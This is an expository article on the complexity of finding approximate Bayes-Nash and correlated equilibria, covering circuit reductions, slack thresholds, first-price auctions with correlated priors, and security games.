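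In Rubinstein's version, each player's action must also include the name of the vertex they are playing. Only vertices that share a neighbour need different names. Each vertex shares a neighbour with at most 3 × 2 = 6 others, so seven names are enough for each side, however large the network is.

The construction relies on correlation. Suppose instead that types are independent, each of the two players has two actions, and costs depend only on the actions and the player's own type. All of a player's types then face the same probability that the opponent takes the first action, so an algorithm only has to search over two probabilities, one for each player. It tries pairs from a grid. For each pair, it finds which actions are nearly best for each type and checks whether the types could produce those probabilities using only those actions. With 201 values per player, or 40,401 pairs, it is guaranteed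 to find an approximate equilibrium with a slack of 1% of the cost range, however many types there are.

We could also remove the correlation from the network construction by rescaling the costs, but with m vertices on each side and three neighbours per vertex, this multiplies some costs by m/3. A slack that was a constant share of the cost range then shrinks to zero relative to that range as the network grows, so the hardness result for constant slack does not carry over to independent types.

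### How players can imitate a circuit

Rubinstein's proof that the network games are hard uses *generalised circuits*. These have variables between 0 and 1 and gates that each tie an output variable to one or two inputs. For example, a gate may require its output to equal the sum of its inputs, capped at 1, to within an error of ε. The gates can form loops, so one can't always calculate the variables in order.

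The proof first turns the problem of finding the end of the route into one of finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function on a high-dimensional cube. A 1989 construction by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis makes this hard even when a constant error is allowed. Rubinstein then builds a circuit that computes the function. Errors could accumulate from gate to gate, but logical gates round clear signals to nearly 0 or 1.

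Finally, each variable becomes a player whose probability of acting is the variable's value. A sum gate with inputs u and v and output w also needs a checker, another player with two possible bets:

- If the checker bets "too low", they earn 1 for each of u and v who acts.
- If the checker bets "too high", they earn 1 if w acts.

Player w wants to act if the checker bets "too low" and to stay out otherwise. As in the earlier game that squares probabilities, these incentives ensure that in equilibrium w's probability equals the sum of u's and v's, capped at 1. Players u and v earn nothing from the gadget, so it doesn't affect what they do.

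If each variable feeds at most two gates, no player has more than three neighbours. Every edge joins a variable to a checker, so the network is bipartite, as the Bayesian construction requires.

### How much slack is enough

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved in October 2026 that finding a solution to a generalised circuit is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 1/6 and takes polynomial time for every constant error of 1/6 or more. Earlier results had established hardness only for errors below 1/10, and the only case known to be easy was an error of at least 1/2, where setting every variable to 1/2 is a solution.

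Games have a similar trivial solution. If a player of a given type has two actions and mixes them equally, their regret is at most half the range of their expected costs, because they take the better action half the time. In the two drivers' game, if everyone mixes equally, the main road has an expected cost of 3. The mix has an expected cost of 3.5 for a hurried driver and 2.5 for a relaxed one, so each has a regret of 0.5, or 12.5% of the cost range.

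Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm that lowers the guaranteed slack from 0.5 to 0.191 for two players with two actions each and types correlated in any way. They measure slack per type, with each type's expected payoff scaled between 0 and 1. For the related network games with two actions per player, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every slack below about 0.088. The edge construction preserves each vertex's regret on the same scale, so hardness for a two-sided network implies hardness for the Bayesian game. These results don't settle the range between 0.088 and 0.191. Players might plausibly ignore a slack of 1%, but that is well inside the hard range. The 19% that the algorithm guarantees would be a large loss in most applications.

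### Games without private types

Constant slack helps much more in ordinary two-player games. In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that when each player has n actions and costs lie between 0 and 1, one can find an approximate equilibrium by searching through short lists of actions.

1. Take an exact equilibrium and draw k actions at random from each player's mixed strategy.
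2. Replace each strategy by the list of draws, with each entry equally likely. If k is above 2 ln(4n)/ε², there is a positive probability that the expected cost of every action changes by at most ε/2.
3. Every action on the lists was a best reply to the original strategies, so it is now within ε of the best. Some pair of lists is therefore an approximate equilibrium.

The algorithm tries every pair of lists and checks each one, so it doesn't need the exact equilibrium as input. The number of pairs is roughly n raised to a power proportional to ln n. This growth is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than exponential. The algorithm is still impractical, because with 1,000 actions and a slack of 0.1 the formula requires lists of about 1,660 draws.

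Private types make this search far larger. The opponents' types may behave differently from one another, and each of a player's own types may be affected by a different few of them. The search therefore needs a separate list for each type, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of types.

Researchers have also found polynomial-time algorithms for a larger slack. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guaranteed slack for two players fell from about 0.339 in 2008 to 1/3 in 2023 and about 0.310 in 2026. The best guarantee it lists for three players is 1/2, and the guarantees approach 1, the whole payoff range, as the number of players grows.

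Deng and colleagues show why the guarantees may have to get worse. They convert the problem of finding an equilibrium with small slack in a game with few players into the problem of finding one with large slack, such as 0.99, in a game with more players. Each player in the new game submits a sequence of action profiles for the original game. Over several rounds, a filter scores the profiles and reduces the weight of sequences with low scores. A player earns 1 only if their sequence keeps its full weight in every round, and the rules make this rare.

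If the players' strategies don't reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game in any round, each player earns almost nothing but could earn nearly 1 by switching to a sequence that almost certainly survives. Any strategy profile with slack below 0.99 must therefore reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, provided the new game has enough rounds and players. The number of players required depends on the two levels of slack but not on the number of actions in the original game.

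This conversion needs no unproved assumption. To conclude that polynomial time is impossible, Deng and colleagues also assume that the search for the end of the route takes nearly exponential time. This assumption is separate from the better-known Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Recent preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude report refutations of that hypothesis, but Deng and colleagues point out that the reported 3-SAT algorithms save only small factors in the exponent, and their assumption already allows for such savings. The PPAD-completeness results for Bayesian games don't depend on either assumption.

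### Pure strategies

If players can't randomise, an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does can be NP-hard. Slack doesn't necessarily remove this difficulty, as Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč proved with the colouring game described earlier.

If three colours are enough for the graph in that game, both players can follow a correct colouring. They then always earn the maximum payoff of 1, so this is an exact equilibrium. If three colours are not enough, then in every pure profile some type can gain at least 0.004. An algorithm that decides whether a pure profile with per-type slack below 0.004 exists would therefore also decide whether three colours are enough. This problem is NP-complete even for graphs in which every vertex has four neighbours, as in the colouring game.

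### First-price auctions with correlated values

The games in these proofs were designed to be hard, but a common economic game, the first-price auction, also poses a hard problem. In this auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid, and ties are broken at random. Suppose the permitted bids are finite and the prior is given as a list of value combinations with their probabilities. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved in 2025 that deciding whether such an auction has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard. A mixed equilibrium always exists, but they left open how hard it is to find.

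*On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) shows that finding an ε-approximate mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some constant ε. With values between 0 and 1, this holds even if the only permitted bids are 0, 1/5 and 2/5.

The proof starts from a simpler game in which every bidder has a fixed value that everybody knows. Each bidder chooses a bid of 0 or 1, and a random draw then selects at most four of them for an auction. A bidder's probability of bidding 1 represents a circuit variable.

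In an auction, such probabilities affect incentives in both directions. Take two bidders, one with a value of 2 and the other with a value of 4. If the second bids 1 with probability p, the first earns 1 − p on average by bidding 0 and 1 − p/2 by bidding 1. Bidding 1 therefore earns p/2 more, so the first bidder's incentive depends on p. Likewise, if the first bids 1 with probability r, the second gains 1 + r/2 by raising their bid. In the network game, the designer could give a gate's input players no payoff from the gate. This is impossible in an auction because every participant has something to win, so a gate may disturb its own inputs.

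Chen and colleagues solve this problem by giving each variable an output bidder with a value of 4 and an input bidder with a value of 2. They combine three kinds of gadget, each made of several auctions and some helper bidders.

- A COPY gadget makes the input bidder's probability nearly equal to the output bidder's. Its auctions together give the output bidder the same payoff from either bid, so they don't influence that bidder.
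- A SUM gadget makes an output bidder's probability nearly equal to the sum of two input bidders' probabilities, capped at 1.
- A NOT gadget makes an output bidder's probability nearly equal to 1 minus an input bidder's.

The SUM and NOT gadgets influence their input bidders, but the COPY auctions happen so much more often that input bidders respond almost entirely to those auctions. An output bidder has a reason to prefer one bid over the other only in the gate that sets its variable. Every gate therefore works approximately as intended, and an approximate equilibrium of the auctions gives a solution to the circuit.

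The last step uses correlated values in place of the random selection of bidders. For each group that could have been selected, the prior contains a combination of values in which the group's members have positive values and everyone else has a value of 0. Bidders may not bid more than their value, so those outside the group bid 0. If everyone in the group also bid 0, those outside it would still share the object in the tie.

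To prevent this, Chen and colleagues raise the group's values and intended bids by 1. Its members should now bid 1 or 2, which always beats the outsiders' bids of 0. Further changes ensure that members rarely bid 0. Dividing everything by 5 gives the three bids in the theorem.

The difficulty lies in choosing bids for positive values, which most bidders rarely have. If the draw selects at most four of n bidders, the average probability of being selected is at most 4/n. With thousands of bidders, a typical bidder's average regret is therefore close to zero, whatever they bid when selected. Keeping regret within a constant slack is difficult only if the slack applies to the types with positive values.

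An equilibrium can be hard to find even without correlation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 result that finding a mixed equilibrium is also PPAD-complete when values are independent but bidders disagree about the prior. When values are independent and bidders share a prior, the problem's complexity remains open for finite lists of values and bids. For continuous values, Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 algorithm that reaches any constant slack in polynomial time under the usual tie-breaking rule.

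### Average slack and circuits with failing gates

Rubinstein's theorem requires every type to have little regret. A small average slack lets a few types have large regret, so some of the circuit's gates can fail completely. An algorithm might use these failures to break the loops that make the circuit hard to solve. When Peng and Rubinstein compared the definitions in 2024, nobody had shown that a constant average slack is hard to reach.

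The missing ingredient was a conjecture from 2016 by Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, called *PCP-for-PPAD* after a theorem about NP problems. It states that, for some constants ε and δ, solving a generalised circuit remains PPAD-hard even if a fraction δ of the gates may fail and the rest only need to hold within ε. From this, we can derive that constant average slack is hard:

1. Turn the circuit into a network game with one player for each variable and one checker for each gate. A gate holds approximately if its checker and output player both have little regret. Each variable is the output of one gate, so if a fraction δ′ of all players have large regrets, at most a fraction 2δ′ of the gates fail. The network game is therefore also hard for some constants, again called ε and δ, when a fraction δ of the players may have regrets above ε.
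2. Turn the network game into a two-player Bayesian game by drawing a random edge, as before. Let there be m vertices on each side and E edges. A vertex with d neighbours and regret R in the network game becomes a type with probability d/E and regret R/d, so it contributes R/E to its player's average regret.
3. Suppose a profile of the Bayesian game has average slack α. The regrets of the vertices on each side then add up to at most αE. Since E is at most 3m, the mean regret of a vertex is at most 3α.
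4. If more than a fraction δ of the vertices on a side had regrets above ε, the mean would be above δε. Setting α = δε/3 rules this out, so the profile solves the network game.

Finding an equilibrium with an average slack of δε/3 is therefore PPAD-hard, even for two players with two actions each. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) combines the conjecture with an assumption about running time, and uses the same kind of two-sided network, in which each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) notes that the conjecture is equivalent to the hardness of network games in which some players may fail.

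The average slack in this argument may be very small. For example, if the network game were hard with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the derivation would give an average slack of about 0.00017. The argument doesn't settle whether an average slack of 1% is easy to reach.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that δ can't be very large either, because if more than a fifth of the gates may fail, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve any generalised circuit for any constant ε. Their algorithm lets the gates for some variables fail so that the remaining variables fall into small groups with no loops between them. It then solves the groups in order, trying values from a grid, and compares the result with two simple assignments. The failing gates work like the firewalls that gave some infinite games an approximate equilibrium.

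OpenAI published a proof of PCP-for-PPAD on 6 October 2026, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". "Quasilinear" means that the translation makes a problem only slightly larger, as the original conjecture required. Together with the derivation above, the theorem implies that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some constant average slack, so switching from the per-type to the average definition doesn't remove the difficulty.

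Some researchers still treat the theorem as an assumption. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) and *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) both present results that depend on it as conditional until human experts have checked the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the problems in the release had complete proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs within four days.

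### Coordinating through a shared signal

The search becomes much easier if the players don't have to randomise independently. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws recommendations from a known distribution and privately tells each player what to do. Nobody can gain by deviating from their recommendation. For example, a coin toss could decide which driver takes the main road that day. Each outcome is one of the game's pure equilibria, so both drivers are willing to follow the coin, whatever their types. The average total cost is the same as in either equilibrium, but the drivers share the main road fairly.

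Peng and Rubinstein find approximate correlated equilibria of Bayesian games through learning, with a separate learner for each type of each player.

1. In each round, every learner chooses a mix of actions.
2. Each learner calculates the expected cost of every action against the other players' current strategies, using its own type's posterior.
3. The learner adjusts its mix to keep its *swap regret* low. This is what it could have saved over all the rounds by consistently replacing each action with another, such as the side road whenever it chose the main road.
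4. After the last round, the mediator picks one of the rounds at random and recommends an action to each player from the mix that their type used in that round.

Every type learns in every round, however unlikely it is to be drawn, so rare types don't need more rounds than common ones. The number of rounds needed for a per-type slack of ε depends on ε and the number of actions k, but not on the number of types. With a standard learning algorithm, it is roughly proportional to k log k / ε². Peng and Rubinstein's method needs far fewer rounds when k is large, since for constant ε the number grows only like a power of log k. The computation in each round increases with the number of types, but the total remains polynomial.

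The circuit argument no longer applies, because the players' probabilities don't have to settle down. In a gadget with a loop, the checker and the output player may keep reacting to each other from round to round. A Nash equilibrium requires fixed probabilities at which neither wants to change, while a correlated equilibrium requires only that no consistent replacement would have helped over the rounds as a whole. The mediator must keep the choice of round secret, since a player who knew it could predict the others' strategies and might want to deviate.

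Correlated equilibria aren't easy to find in every game. Anagnostides and colleagues study games in which each player's strategies form a general polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides that may have exponentially many corners. They prove that finding a correlated equilibrium with very small slack in these games is PPAD-complete if the answer has to be a list of polynomially many profiles.

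The proof uses a set of points in which each point is an average of the images of points in the set under a function. Such a set is easy to find when the error ε is constant, because one can apply the function about 1/ε times and keep every point. Finding one becomes as hard as finding a fixed point when the error must shrink as the dimension grows and the size of the set is limited. In this setting, allowing constant slack makes the problem easier.

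### Security games

In a security game, a defender decides which targets to protect and an attacker decides which one to attack. Both may have private information that comes from the same source. For example, a weakness in an airport's fence may show up in the defender's inspection reports and also reach the attacker as a tip. No one has yet determined how hard it is to find a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of such games when the two sides' types are correlated and their stakes differ.

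An exact equilibrium is easy to find when the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss, even if types are correlated, because a linear programme can compute it. Its variables are the probabilities with which each defender type chooses its actions and, for each attacker type, the most that type can contribute to the defender's average loss. The programme minimises the sum of these maximum contributions. Its size grows with the number of types and actions, so it remains manageable unless the defender has a huge number of possible patrols.

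The attacker and defender in a security game often value targets differently. For example, an attacker may want publicity from a target that matters little to the defender. Rubinstein's theorem doesn't settle whether an approximate equilibrium is easy to find in such games, because its gadgets require players who have no stake in some of their interactions, whereas protecting the attacked target in a security game always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

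This opposition makes some security games behave like games with equal stakes. In 2011, Dmytro Korzhyk and co-authors showed that in games without private types where the attacker chooses one target, any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker. The two sides therefore don't have to coordinate on one equilibrium. This property can fail if the attacker can choose several targets. An extension to correlated types would have to account for how the defender's beliefs about the attacker change with each inspection report.
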